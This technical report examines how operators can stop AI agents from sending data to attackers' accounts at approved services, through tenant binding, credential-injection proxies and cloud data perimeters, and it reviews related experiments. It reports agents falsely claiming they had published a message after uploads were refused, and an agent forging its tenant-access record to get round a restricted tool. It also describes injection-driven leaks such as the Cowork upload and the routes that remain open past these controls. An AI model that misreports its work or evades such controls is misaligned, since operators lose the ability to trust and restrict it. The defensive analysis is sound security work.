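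The case for DLP is stronger when leaks are accidental. At Uber, ADR found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that people had inadvertently shared outside the company's network. Analysts could not review all the alerts by hand, and by the time an alert appeared, the credential had often already left. Uber therefore added a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the coding agent, using only patterns and entropy rather than a language model. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%.

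This simple filter probably works so well because a careless person doesn't disguise a key, and because a working key rarely belongs in a prompt. The figure doesn't account for keys the filter missed, and Gorijala's tool, which uses similar techniques, missed about a fifth. A filter that needs few resources and is nearly always right when it flags something is worth having, even if it misses some leaks.

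It would need one change to work on an agent's outgoing traffic, because requests to an approved service normally carry a key, and a filter that blocked every key would block all of the agent's authenticated work. The operator could have it search the address and body of each request and ignore the header where the login key belongs. The filter would then catch a password that the agent had copied into a public post by mistake, but it would not have caught the Cowork upload, in which the attacker's key served as the login key.

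## How does tenant binding work?

Tenant binding can distinguish between uploads of the same file to different accounts, which a content filter can't do. The operator knows which tenants it approves, but tenant binding also requires knowing which tenant the request's credential belongs to, and often only the service can determine that.

Developers have three main ways to bring these facts together. The proxy can send the operator's list to the service, refuse every credential except one it already knows, or supply the credential itself.

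### The proxy sends a list and the service decides

Claude for Government is a version of Claude in which each agency has its own tenant. Its documentation from Anthropic describes a restriction meant for people such as contractors, who may hold accounts with several agencies. The aim is to keep work done on one agency's network inside that agency's tenant:

1. The agency's proxy decrypts each request to Claude for Government.
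2. It deletes any tenant restriction header that the client sent, then adds its own, which lists the IDs of the permitted tenants.
3. It encrypts the request again and forwards it.
4. Claude for Government authenticates the user as usual, which establishes the user's tenant.
5. It compares that tenant with the list. If the tenant is missing from the list, it refuses the request with a 403 error, the standard web code for "forbidden".

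The proxy needs only the IDs of the approved tenants. It doesn't have to recognise keys, so the rule keeps working when the service issues new ones. The header can only narrow access, because a user still needs a valid account with a tenant on the list.

The check applies at sign-in and on every later request, whether it comes from the web app, the desktop app, Claude Code or a program that calls the API directly. Direct API calls matter most for agents. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions may never sign in, because the attacker can give it a working key.

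#### Why the proxy must replace the client's header

A client can send a header of the same name listing any tenant. If the proxy adds its own header without removing the client's, both values may reach the service. Depending on how the proxy combines them, the request either fails or bypasses the restriction. Anthropic warns that this mistake is easy to overlook because ordinary clients don't send the header, so their traffic works normally.

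It advises administrators to use a proxy's "set" or "overwrite" action and to avoid "add" or "append". However, vendors use these words differently. In Trend Micro's gateway, the "Add" action for a custom header replaces any existing value. Administrators therefore have to test what the action does.

#### Invalid and missing headers

Claude for Government rejects a request if the header is empty, contains an invalid ID, lists more than 64 tenants or appears more than once. If an administrator mistypes the agency's ID and makes it invalid, someone will notice that requests are failing. If the service ignored the bad header instead, everyone's requests would succeed and the restriction would be off without anyone knowing.

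Google made the opposite choice for Gemini Code Assist, its coding assistant. According to *Control Network Access to Gemini Code Assist with User Domain Restrictions*, a header without at least one valid domain name has no effect. A typo in the header can therefore silently remove the control.

Claude for Government also applies no restriction when the header is missing. The administrator doesn't switch anything on at the service, so the header is the only sign that a request comes from a restricted network. Without it, the service can't distinguish an ordinary customer's request from one sent by an agent that has bypassed its sandbox's proxy.

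The rule has to be sent with the request, because letting each tenant require the header for its own accounts would not help much. The service has to refuse access to the attacker's tenant, and the attacker has no reason to turn on such a requirement.

Anthropic offers a similar control to organisations on Enterprise plans and to those that use its developer console. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* says that the control covers the web and desktop apps, API keys, and OAuth tokens (which let a program act for a signed-in user). As documented, the check should refuse an attacker's key like the one in the Cowork case if the request passes through a proxy that adds the header.

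### Does the check cover only sign-in?

When a user signs in, a service typically issues an access token, which the user's programs send with each later request. A check at sign-in can stop the service from issuing a token for an unapproved account, but it can't stop someone from bringing in a token issued elsewhere, which is how a key planted in a document arrives.

Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* makes the distinction explicit. It calls the check at sign-in "authentication plane" protection and the check on later requests "data plane" protection, and gives the example of an attacker who copies a token from another device. In the original version of Microsoft's control, the header listed the permitted tenants, so the header's maximum length limited the list. The current header instead identifies a policy stored in Microsoft's cloud. An organisation can apply it in three ways:

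- **A company proxy** adds the header to sign-in traffic. This covers sign-in only.
- **A device policy on Windows** covers both sign-in and later requests, for Microsoft's Edge browser and for apps that use Windows' own networking software.
- **Global Secure Access**, Microsoft's own network service, covers sign-in on any operating system, but later requests only to Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data.

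Microsoft says that the last of these prevents someone from reusing a Graph token obtained on another device. The Windows policy doesn't help with an agent in a Linux sandbox, so Graph may be the only Microsoft service for which the operator can get the later check. Microsoft also says its restrictions don't cover a user who copies a Microsoft-issued token from a home computer and uses it at work with another company's app, such as Slack.

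Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, also uses a header. Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* describes a proxy that adds a list of permitted domains to every request to google.com and its subdomains, but the only effect it mentions is on sign-in. It warns that people may still be able to use some services anonymously. Google makes it optional to stop users from inserting their own header, whereas Anthropic requires it.

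This header might not stop an agent from using a foreign key. Google also serves APIs from googleapis.com, which the Workspace instructions don't cover.

OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a header that lists permitted workspaces, which are OpenAI's equivalent of tenants. When a user logs in, ChatGPT silently filters out workspaces that aren't on the list, and it returns a 403 error only if none remain. The proxy adds the header only to requests to chatgpt.com, so the control doesn't cover api.openai.com, where programs send requests with an API key.

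ChatGPT also works without an account, and a company has to block that use with a separate rule. The desktop and mobile apps pin their certificates, so they won't work behind an intercepting proxy until the company adds its own certificate to the apps' list. These details are more relevant to a company that manages its employees' devices than to an operator who needs to restrict an agent's API calls.

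| Service | The header identifies | Documented coverage | If the header is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Tenants | Sign-in and every later request | Request refused |
| Claude (commercial) | Organisations | Web, apps, API keys and OAuth tokens | Request refused |
| Microsoft, through a company proxy | A stored policy | Sign-in only | Not documented |
| Google Workspace | Domains | Sign-in | Not documented |
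| Gemini Code Assist | Domains | Requests to the service | No restriction |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Workspaces | Login and access to workspaces at chatgpt.com | Request refused |

### An attempt at a common standard

An operator has to configure a separate header for each service. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists six services whose account headers Microsoft's gateway can add: ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub, Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox. Each service uses its own header name and kind of ID.

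Rodrigues (2023) submitted an Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard, describing a single header that any cloud provider could read. The header would contain either a list pairing providers with permitted tenants or an address from which a provider could fetch that list.

Rodrigues gives the example of a company that uses two cloud providers, only one of which supports tenant restrictions. The company can't block either provider, so an employee can upload its data to a personal account at the one without restrictions. At the time, Rodrigues knew of only a couple of providers that offered this control. Under the proposal, a company could block any provider that hadn't adopted the common header. Rodrigues suggested requiring providers to prove adoption by answering a challenge.

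The draft also describes a weakness in checks at sign-in. Many organisations let employees sign in to several services through one identity provider, a company that verifies users on behalf of other services. If only that provider enforces the restriction, an employee whose personal account uses a different provider never encounters it. Rodrigues therefore wanted the restriction applied wherever a service's sign-in takes place.

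An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 11 January 2024. More services have headers now than Rodrigues knew of in 2023, but the different header names in Microsoft's list suggest that services have not adopted a common one. For a service that offers no header, the operator needs a check that works without the service's help.

### The proxy accepts only one credential

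After the Cowork leak, Anthropic made the decision in its own proxy:

1. Each Cowork virtual machine receives a token for its own session. The token has fewer permissions than the user's own credentials, and Anthropic can revoke it separately.
2. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's API.
3. The proxy compares the credential in each request with the session's token. It passes the request if they match and rejects it if they don't.
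4. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from somewhere else.

The proxy needs to recognize only one token. It rejects every other key without checking who owns it, including a key that an attacker created a minute ago in an unknown account.

#### Why the proxy is where the request starts

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine (VM) because "only the VM knows provenance", meaning where the request came from. On Anthropic's servers, an upload made with an attacker's key looks like a customer storing files in their own account.

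A tenant restriction header gives the server some of this missing information by showing that the request came from a network with a rule. In principle, Cowork's proxy could have added a header listing the user's organisation and left the decision to the server. The server would then have admitted any key belonging to the organisation, while Cowork's check admits only the token for that session.

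A proxy outside the virtual machine can still identify where a request came from. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a production system in which one such proxy serves many sandboxes. Each run of an agent gets a short-lived signed token that its programs present to the proxy. The token identifies the customer and what the run may do. Each sandbox also has its own network connection, which leads only to the proxy.

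This design keeps the proxy separate from the code it restrains, but it takes more work to set up. Cowork's version is simpler because each virtual machine needs to recognise only its own token.

#### Why the token check is not enough

Some services can fetch content from an address given in a request. The service makes that connection itself, so the connection bypasses the agent's proxy and isn't checked against the allowlist. This could happen even when the request carries the correct token. Blocking the headers that trigger these fetches prevents an agent from using an approved account to get around the other network rules.

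Checking for an exact match is easy when there is only one valid credential. If an agent uses several accounts at the same service, or tokens that change every hour, something has to keep the proxy's list of valid credentials up to date. The proxy also has to check the right part of each request for the credential, and that location can differ between services. An operator who needs this for a dozen services would have to maintain much more code than Anthropic needs for one.

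### The proxy supplies the credential

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends credential injection for giving agents access to services:

1. The operator stores the real key outside the agent's environment.
2. The agent sends a request with no key or with a placeholder. simedw uses placeholders because some software crashes at startup if no key is present.
3. The proxy checks that the operator has approved the destination for that key, and adds the real key to the request.
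4. The proxy forwards the request, and the service authenticates it as usual.

The proxy controls which requests receive the key, so it needs a record of which key goes with which service. The service doesn't need any special feature.

Anthropic also describes two ways to keep the key away from the agent without decrypting HTTPS traffic. Claude Code can send its model requests unencrypted to a nearby proxy, which adds the key and encrypts the requests before forwarding them. For other services, the operator can give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. The agent can then use only the functions that the tool offers.

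#### What injection protects

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for agents in healthcare. It reports that an audit found credentials scattered through startup scripts and configuration files. The design moves them to a separate container beside each agent, which adds them to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still make requests through that container, but can't copy the credentials and use them elsewhere. The container also limits how often the agent can make requests, where they go and how much data each one carries.

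If the sandbox needs a key that the agent can read, the operator can make that key nearly useless to a thief by limiting what it authorises. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that only lets the sandbox connect to OpenAI's service as a working environment.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how the company's sandboxes for agents partly protect against keys leaking through a service's reply. After the proxy inserts what Docker calls a custom secret, it searches the response for that secret and masks it. The proxy recognises several common encodings of the secret, but Docker warns that it can't catch every way a service might transform it.

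*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) rates the threats to a system of this kind before and after keys move to a protected store. Each score multiplies likelihood by impact:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a key in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| A key reaches the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector with more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

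The scores are judgements, and according to the paper they rank priorities rather than give probabilities. The pattern still makes sense, because injection makes a key much harder to steal but doesn't stop an agent that follows malicious instructions from misusing whatever access the proxy provides.

#### Can the agent still use someone else's key?

If the attacker supplies a key, as in the Cowork case, the result depends on what the proxy does with a credential already in the request.

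Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header on HTTPS requests to services that its sandboxes support directly. If an agent sends a request with an attacker's key, the proxy replaces that key with the operator's, so an upload to a storage service would go to the operator's account instead of the attacker's. NVIDIA describes a similar step in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, which removes any credential the agent supplies from requests to a language model and adds the real one.

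With Docker's custom secrets, the proxy instead looks for a placeholder in particular headers and replaces it with the real key. It would leave an attacker's key unchanged, because that key isn't a placeholder. Both approaches keep the operator's key out of the sandbox, but only overwriting also binds the request to the operator's account.

Overwriting has gaps too. Docker's proxy doesn't inject keys into unencrypted HTTP requests or remove credentials the client has put in them. It also has nothing to inject for a service where the operator has no key. If an operator allows a code-hosting site only so the agent can download public files, for example, the proxy may have no rule about credentials for that site, and an attacker's key could go through. A service may also accept a credential in more than one header, so the proxy has to clear all of them.

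*Credentials should never reach the model*, a post by the software vendor DataRobot, advises operators to plan for an agent that brings its own token and to block any direct path around the component holding the keys.

So an operator who wants injection to stop this kind of leak should have the proxy overwrite or refuse unapproved credentials at every allowed service, including services for which the proxy holds no key.

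### Whose storage can the request reach?

Someone can also use an approved credential to send data to the wrong place. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a developer who sets up storage in a personal account and configures it to accept uploads made with the company's credentials. A check on the credential alone would approve such an upload, because the credential belongs to the company.

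Cloud providers therefore let an organisation restrict the resource as well as the identity. AWS has two kinds of policy for this:

- **A service control policy** applies to the organisation's own identities. It can forbid them to use any resource outside the organisation, whatever other permissions they have. It doesn't affect an attacker's credential, which belongs to a different organisation.
- **A VPC endpoint policy** applies to a network path, namely a private connection between the organisation's cloud network and an AWS service. It can require that both the identity and the resource belong to the organisation, so it also refuses an attacker's credential. It covers only requests that use that connection.

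AWS enforces both policies itself, so the operator doesn't need an intercepting proxy for them. An operator can cover both kinds of leak by requiring all of the agent's AWS traffic to use the private connection. If the agent finds another route but uses the company's credentials, the service control policy is a second barrier.

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* also describes rules that let an organisation refuse requests from unexpected networks to its own resources, which makes a stolen key less useful to someone outside. AWS calls all of these controls coarse-grained and says they don't replace detailed permissions. Some don't work with every AWS service.

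Organisations need exceptions. For example, Amazon's machine-learning service keeps ready-made models in storage that Amazon owns, and a business partner may ask for uploads to its own storage. In AWS's example policy, the exception for a partner specifies both the storage area's name and the account that owns it. If the partner deletes the storage area, a stranger could create a new one with the same name. The policy would detect the change of owner, whereas an allowlist entry for the exact hostname would not.

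Google Cloud uses a header for the same purpose. According to Google Cloud, the customer's proxy adds a list of approved organisations, and the service inspects every request and decides whether to allow it based on which organisation owns the resource. *Configure organization restrictions* tells administrators to make sure the proxy overrides any value a user supplies.

The administrator can apply this rule to all requests to the supported services, or exempt reads from storage. Google Cloud offers the exemption because many websites keep images and other public files in its storage, and the strict setting would break those sites for the company's users. With the exemption, the rule would still block an agent's uploads to an attacker's storage. But the agent could download files from there, and those files could contain further instructions.

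### What happens to each request

None of these controls can fully handle a request that doesn't pass through the component applying it. If the sandbox leaves another route open, a foreign key sent over that route works as it would from anywhere else on the internet.

The table shows how each control handles a request with an approved credential, a request with a valid credential from someone else's account (a foreign key), and a request that reaches the service without passing through the proxy or private connection. The entries for foreign keys under injection and most entries in the last column are inferences from how the controls work.

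| Control | Who decides | Approved credential | Foreign credential | Request that misses the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header checked on every request (Claude for Government) | The service | Allowed | Refused | Any valid credential works |
| Header checked at sign-in (Microsoft, through a company proxy) | The service | Allowed | Refused at sign-in, but a token from elsewhere works | Any valid credential works |
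| One permitted token (Cowork) | The proxy | Allowed if it is the session's token | Refused | Any valid credential works |
| Injection that overwrites (Docker's supported services, over HTTPS) | The proxy | Added by the proxy | Replaced with the operator's | A placeholder fails, but a foreign key works |
| Injection that fills in a placeholder (Docker's custom secrets) | The proxy | Added by the proxy | Passes unchanged | A placeholder fails, but a foreign key works |
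| Service control policy (AWS) | AWS | Allowed only for approved resources | Not affected | Still restricts the organisation's own credentials |
| VPC endpoint policy (AWS) | AWS | Allowed only for approved resources | Refused | The policy doesn't apply |
| Organisation header (Google Cloud) | Google Cloud | Allowed only for approved organisations' resources | Refused for resources outside those organisations | No restriction from the header |

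## Has tenant binding stopped exfiltration in practice and in tests?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether checking the account stops an agent from leaking files. The case for tenant binding rests mainly on an argument and on Anthropic's description of how it fixed Cowork. Researchers have tested related controls that filter requests by destination or content, and some would have produced a different result from an account check.

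### The argument for tenant binding

Suppose an operator has approved files.example.com and wants to stop an agent from sending files to a stranger's account there. The argument that tenant binding will do this has three premises:

1. All of the agent's traffic passes through the mediator, the component that enforces the rule.
2. Every write to the service needs a credential that identifies a tenant.
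3. Data stored in the approved tenant stays unreadable to outsiders.

If all three hold, a foreign account cannot receive the data. Every upload has to pass through the mediator and needs a credential that ties it to a tenant. If the operator hasn't approved that tenant, the upload fails. Successful uploads end up in the operator's own storage, where the attacker can't read them.

The argument depends on the check never accepting a foreign credential as an approved one. It also covers only one service at a time, so an operator who allows ten services needs the premises to hold for all ten.

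The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) defend a similar approach to a different problem, which is how to keep an agent that works for one tenant from reading another's data. They assume that the attacker completely controls what the agent requests and require the protection to hold anyway. They argue that a filter that detects attacks always misses some, so a few will get through if the attacker makes enough requests.

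Tenant binding fails if one of its premises is false or its code is wrong, and then it may fail every time, so it has no miss rate of that kind. A useful test therefore has to check the premises and the code. Measuring how often a model falls for an injection would reveal little about either.

### Which premises does the Cowork repair meet?

As Anthropic describes it, the repair fully meets the requirement for a credential, because the proxy rejects any request to Anthropic's API that doesn't carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy would refuse an upload without that token even if some function of the API accepted uploads without a login.

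The requirement that all traffic pass through the mediator is met only for code inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the machine still enforces network controls on that code. The block on server-side fetches also closes one way around the proxy. But Anthropic has moved the local servers that give Claude extra tools out of the virtual machine, so their traffic doesn't pass through this proxy.

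An upload the agent makes with the session token should go to the user's own approved account, but Anthropic says little about whether outsiders could read what the agent stores there.

### Has anyone outside Anthropic tested the repair?

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* partly confirms this. The company examined Cowork's logs, application code and disk image, and the certificates that programs inside the virtual machine received. The certificate for api.anthropic.com came from Cowork's own root, so the proxy was decrypting that traffic. GitHub and the Python and JavaScript package registries presented their genuine certificates, so the proxy was passing that traffic along without decrypting it. Attempts to bypass the proxy with direct connections failed.

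Some of Pluto Security's findings match the advice for interception proxies. Cowork creates a new root certificate each time the virtual machine starts and keeps the private key only in memory, so there is no shared key to steal. The proxy also uses an existing open-source library for interception, so Anthropic had to write less of the TLS code.

Anthropic says the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, while Pluto Security says it runs on the user's computer. The certificate's name refers to a program that runs inside the virtual machine, which fits Anthropic's account. A proxy on the user's computer would be better protected from the agent's code.

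Pluto Security confirmed that the proxy intercepts the right traffic, but it didn't report sending a request with another account's key, so it didn't show that the proxy blocks such requests. Repeating PromptArmor's demonstration on a repaired version would test this. As of July 2026, PromptArmor had not added a retest to its write-up of the leak, and no one else seems to have published one.

Other outside work on Cowork concerned different weaknesses. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), researchers at the security company Armadin removed the network restrictions from Cowork's virtual machine on Windows. Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. The report doesn't mention the account check.

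Anthropic's account of the repair may also no longer match what most users run. It describes a virtual machine on the user's own computer, but TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* indicates that by July 2026 Cowork ran in the cloud by default.

A check inside Cowork also doesn't protect Anthropic's other products, such as the chat product, where researchers found the same route. Each product that lets an agent reach the API needs its own check, because the servers can't distinguish one product's requests from another's.

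A lack of reported leaks since the repair would be weak evidence that it works, because such a leak looks like an authorised request in the log and the victim might never find out.

### Approving the destination and the content

Singh and Srinivasa's *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (November 2026) tests a mediator that checks where a request is going. The agent has to send a status report to an approved service. In the attack most relevant here, the agent receives a hidden instruction to send a secret to the same service. The operator has already approved that service, so a rule about destinations would allow the request.

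Singh and Srinivasa used a locally run open-weight model, Gemma 4, and put a new made-up secret in each run. Two local servers stood in for the approved service and an unapproved one. A separate observer recorded what reached each server and which files changed, without relying on the controls' own logs. The researchers compared five policies:

- **No controls.** The agent can use the network and change files.
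- **Guard only.** A program checks each action the model proposes, including the destination of a request, before the agent carries it out.
- **Sandbox only.** The agent's tools have no network access and can't change protected files.
- **Mediation.** The guard and sandbox are both in place, and a mediator outside the sandbox sends the requests that the guard approves.
- **Mediation with a content check.** The mediator also refuses a request that contains a complete line from a sensitive file.

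#### The 110-run pilot

The pilot had seven attack tasks and four legitimate ones. The researchers ran each task twice under each policy, 110 runs in all. None ended in an error. "Harmful" means the secret reached either server, or the agent contacted the unapproved server or changed a protected file.

| Policy | Harmful attack runs | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
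| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 |
| Mediation | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Mediation with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 |

The sandbox stopped every attack but also blocked both runs of the one task that required an upload. Mediation allowed both uploads, but it also let the secret through in both runs of the attack that used the approved service, because the guard checked only the destination. The content check stopped those two leaks without blocking the legitimate uploads.

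These numbers are small, and the two leaks under mediation come from one attack run twice. Half of the attack runs did no harm even without controls, so a zero in the table partly reflects attacks that would have failed anyway. The researchers calculate that zero harmful runs out of 14 is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 19% on these tasks.

All 70 attack runs, including the 11 harmful ones, completed the legitimate part of the task, so a user who checked only whether the report had arrived would have noticed nothing wrong.

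#### Where the content check failed

In a larger set of 300 runs, the content check let through 2 of 36 attack runs, both on the same task. The agent had sent the secret value without the label that preceded it in the file, so no complete line matched.

A separate study of 72 runs included attacks in which the agent encoded the secret before sending it. The content check missed these too. The observer detected five encoded leaks but missed three others, which the researchers later found by decoding the messages the servers had received. This correction raised the number of harmful attack runs under the guard-only policy from two of six to four of six.

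The researchers then ran 80 more tests with existing tools, using NVIDIA's OpenShell as the sandbox and SafeAgents as a guard that can refer an action to a judge. The same model served as both agent and judge. They left 12 of these runs unscored because the judge didn't return a usable verdict. When they replayed the failed cases with a higher limit on the judge's output length, it returned a verdict every time, so it had probably reached the original limit while still reasoning.

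With mediation, 2 of the 7 valid attack runs were harmful. If all 5 invalid runs had also been harmful, the total would have been 7 of 12. The judge's failures don't explain the two known leaks, because the guard never sent it those requests.

#### Permitting only one message

Singh and Srinivasa also tried listing exactly what the agent could send. In a 12-run experiment, the mediator accepted only four versions of one public status message. It refused both attacks. It also refused both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a slightly different form. After each of the four refusals, the agent wrongly reported that it had published the message. In a test of only four runs, a revised rule that accepted several kinds of line break allowed both legitimate uploads and still refused both attacks.

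A rule like this can be very strict because the operator knows the whole message in advance. It wouldn't work for an agent that uploads a different report every day. An account check avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on what the file contains.

#### What an account check would have done

None of these experiments involved tenants or credentials. In the attack on the approved service, the request went to the destination the operator intended for status reports. If that service had used accounts and the agent had used the operator's account, an account check would also have allowed the leak.

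Whether such a delivery helps an attacker depends on who can read what the service receives. The researchers counted it as harmful because their policy barred the secret from both servers. If the service publishes the messages, the attacker can read the secret there, but if only the operator can read them, the secret is in the wrong place and hasn't reached an outsider. The study is therefore good evidence that approving a destination isn't enough, but it doesn't test whether approving an account would be enough.

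### AgentBouncer's results

The proxy in Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer considers more of each request. A language model receives the request's method, address and body, along with the user's task and the command the agent is running. The model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The system judges file access and other operations in the same way.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them, which gave 340 attacks. Each ran alongside a real programming task, and the researchers also ran the 85 tasks without any attack. They compared AgentBouncer with five other defences:

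| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Classifier that checks the initial prompt (LlamaGuard-Prompt) | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Model that compares each action with a plan (Drift) | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| Monitor that reacts after an event (AgentSentinel) | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Classifier that checks each tool call (LlamaGuard-Tool) | 11.47% | 1.18% |
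| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |

AgentBouncer stopped most attacks with no apparent loss of useful work. The gap between it and the unprotected agent was about 1.5 percentage points, little more than one task in 85. Only LlamaGuard-Tool came close on security, by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. AgentBouncer denied an operation during 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of those calls failed as a result, because most programs could continue without the denied operation.

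Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of a step that isn't clearly malicious by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Data theft over the network was easier to recognise. In one attack, a hidden program tried to send a configuration file to an outside server, and AgentBouncer blocked every attempt. AgentSentinel, which couldn't read a request's address or body, classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. The two systems differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that reading the request helps.

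#### Time and cost

AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to each task. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost.

The overhead stays this low because the language model makes very few of the decisions. A typical task produced 28,167 decisions, and the model made about eight. A list of routine permissions and a store of earlier decisions handled the rest. Joos and Pradel estimate that without these, judging one task's operations would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours.

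They also removed the model and denied everything that the list didn't permit. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks, mainly because it could no longer save its changes. A fixed rule about accounts should block far less useful work, because the operator can usually say in advance which accounts the agent needs, even when nobody can predict which files it will edit.

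#### Does AgentBouncer check the account?

AgentBouncer's model receives a description of the request without its headers, which usually contain the login key. The model might see a key in the agent's command, but it has no information about which keys belong to the operator. It might refuse an upload like Cowork's because the task doesn't call for one. If the task did involve uploading files to that service, the model would have little reason to refuse.

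In the data theft that Joos and Pradel describe, the data also went to a server the attacker controlled, which an ordinary allowlist could have blocked. They measured the effects of several parts of the system by replacing or removing them, but they didn't do this for the network proxy. The results are encouraging for mediation in general, but they don't show how much an account check would add.

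### The nearest tests of an account check

Researchers would have to run the same upload attack through the same proxy with the account check on and off to isolate the check's effect. No published trial appears to have done this, though three from autumn 2026 come close in different ways.

Zhao (2026) made the right kind of comparison in *Aegis OS*, testing 80 attacks with and without a system that runs coding agents in isolation. The attacks fell into eight categories, including misuse of an approved domain. All of them succeeded without the system and none succeeded with it. When Zhao switched off one component at a time, the attacks that component was meant to stop began to work again. But the proxy's rule for using a stored key depends on the request's domain, method and path, not on whose account the request would reach, so none of the comparisons measures the effect of an account check.

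*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tested credential injection, in which a proxy was supposed to add the operator's key only to requests for one particular service. All five checks passed. The key worked for that service, and other servers didn't receive it. Checking that the key worked was important, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have kept the key from other servers. The checks covered only the operator's key, so they don't apply to the Cowork case, where the key belonged to the attacker.

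Baig and colleagues ran the trial closest to tenant binding, in which they varied how an agent's tools select a tenant. Many services let the caller name a tenant and then check that the caller is allowed to access it. This is risky if an agent's credential covers several tenants, as it might for someone who manages several hotels. An attacker can persuade the agent to request the wrong hotel's data, and the check will approve the request.

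The researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of the trials, the agent could name a tenant and had a plausible reason to ask for one outside its current job. It made such a request 26 times, and the service supplied the data every time. When the researchers removed the tenant from the tool's inputs and took it from the login credential instead, the agent could not make such a request through the tool.

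These trials tested whether an agent could read another tenant's data. They support using the credential to determine which tenant a request can reach, but they don't show that a proxy can stop an upload to an attacker's account. They also show that an agent can defeat this kind of control if it can change the information the control relies on. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around the restricted tool by forging the record of which tenants it could access. A tenant restriction header has a similar weakness if the proxy doesn't remove any copy the agent set before adding the real one.

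## Which routes stay open when the account check works?

An operator can refuse every foreign credential and still lose data. Each remaining route exists because one of the three assumptions behind tenant binding fails: some traffic bypasses the mediator, some services accept data without identifying a tenant, and an approved tenant can pass on the data it holds. Most of the published examples come from vendors' documentation, which is good evidence that a route exists because vendors have little reason to invent gaps in their own products. The documentation rarely shows whether anyone has used the route.

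### Traffic that misses the mediator

The tenant restriction in Claude for Government doesn't apply to a laptop on another network, because the agency's proxy never adds its header to the laptop's requests. Anthropic advises agencies to combine the restriction with controls that route managed devices' traffic through the proxy. Staff who work elsewhere then depend on that proxy for every request.

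An agent that runs on its vendor's servers is outside the customer's network. When Cowork runs in the cloud, a company's proxy handles the user's connection to Claude but not the connections that the agent's code makes. Anthropic lets organisations turn cloud sessions off, and they are off by default on Enterprise plans. Without them, a scheduled task can run only while the user's computer is on.

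Data can also leave through name lookups, which are easier to forget. Before a program connects to a domain, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the address. That query may travel on to a server run by the domain's owner, so the name can carry a little data even if the program never connects. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for a product that runs code in isolated environments, describes a policy that leaves this route open. If the operator allows ranges of network addresses but lists no domains, code in the sandbox can look up any name.

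Listing domains restricts the lookups, and Vercel's strictest setting blocks them along with all other traffic. That setting suits an agent that already has everything it needs. In Vercel's example, the operator installs packages and downloads data with the network open, then closes it before the untrusted work begins. If the agent later needs another package, it can't download it.

#### Which rules apply outside Cowork's virtual machine?

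Cowork's account check covers the code that Claude runs in the virtual machine. Claude also uses tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides such tools, and Anthropic uses the term "connector" for Claude's link to an MCP server.

For Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic says that an organisation's network egress permissions don't apply to MCP servers, web search or web fetch, which retrieves a page. They also don't apply to Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. Other limits apply, depending on the tool:

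| Tool | Where its connections start | Organisation's egress rules apply? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude runs locally | Virtual machine | Yes | Account check on Anthropic's API |
| Local MCP server | User's computer | No | Administrators can disable local servers |
| Remote connector | Anthropic's servers | No | Permissions of the connected account, and approval for tools that can write |
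| Web search and web fetch | Anthropic's servers | No | Fetches only search results and addresses the user has shared; owners can turn search off |
| Claude in Chrome | User's computer | No | Its own lists of allowed and blocked sites |

Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about web fetch. The *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* places it on the user's computer, under the organisation's network settings. The table follows the guide for Team and Enterprise plans, which is probably newer because it explains how to retrieve Cowork sessions through the Compliance API, which the overview lists as unavailable.

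Remote connectors also bypass a company's gateway. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude connects to them from Anthropic's cloud even when Cowork runs on the user's computer. No proxy on the company's side can therefore check which account a connector uses.

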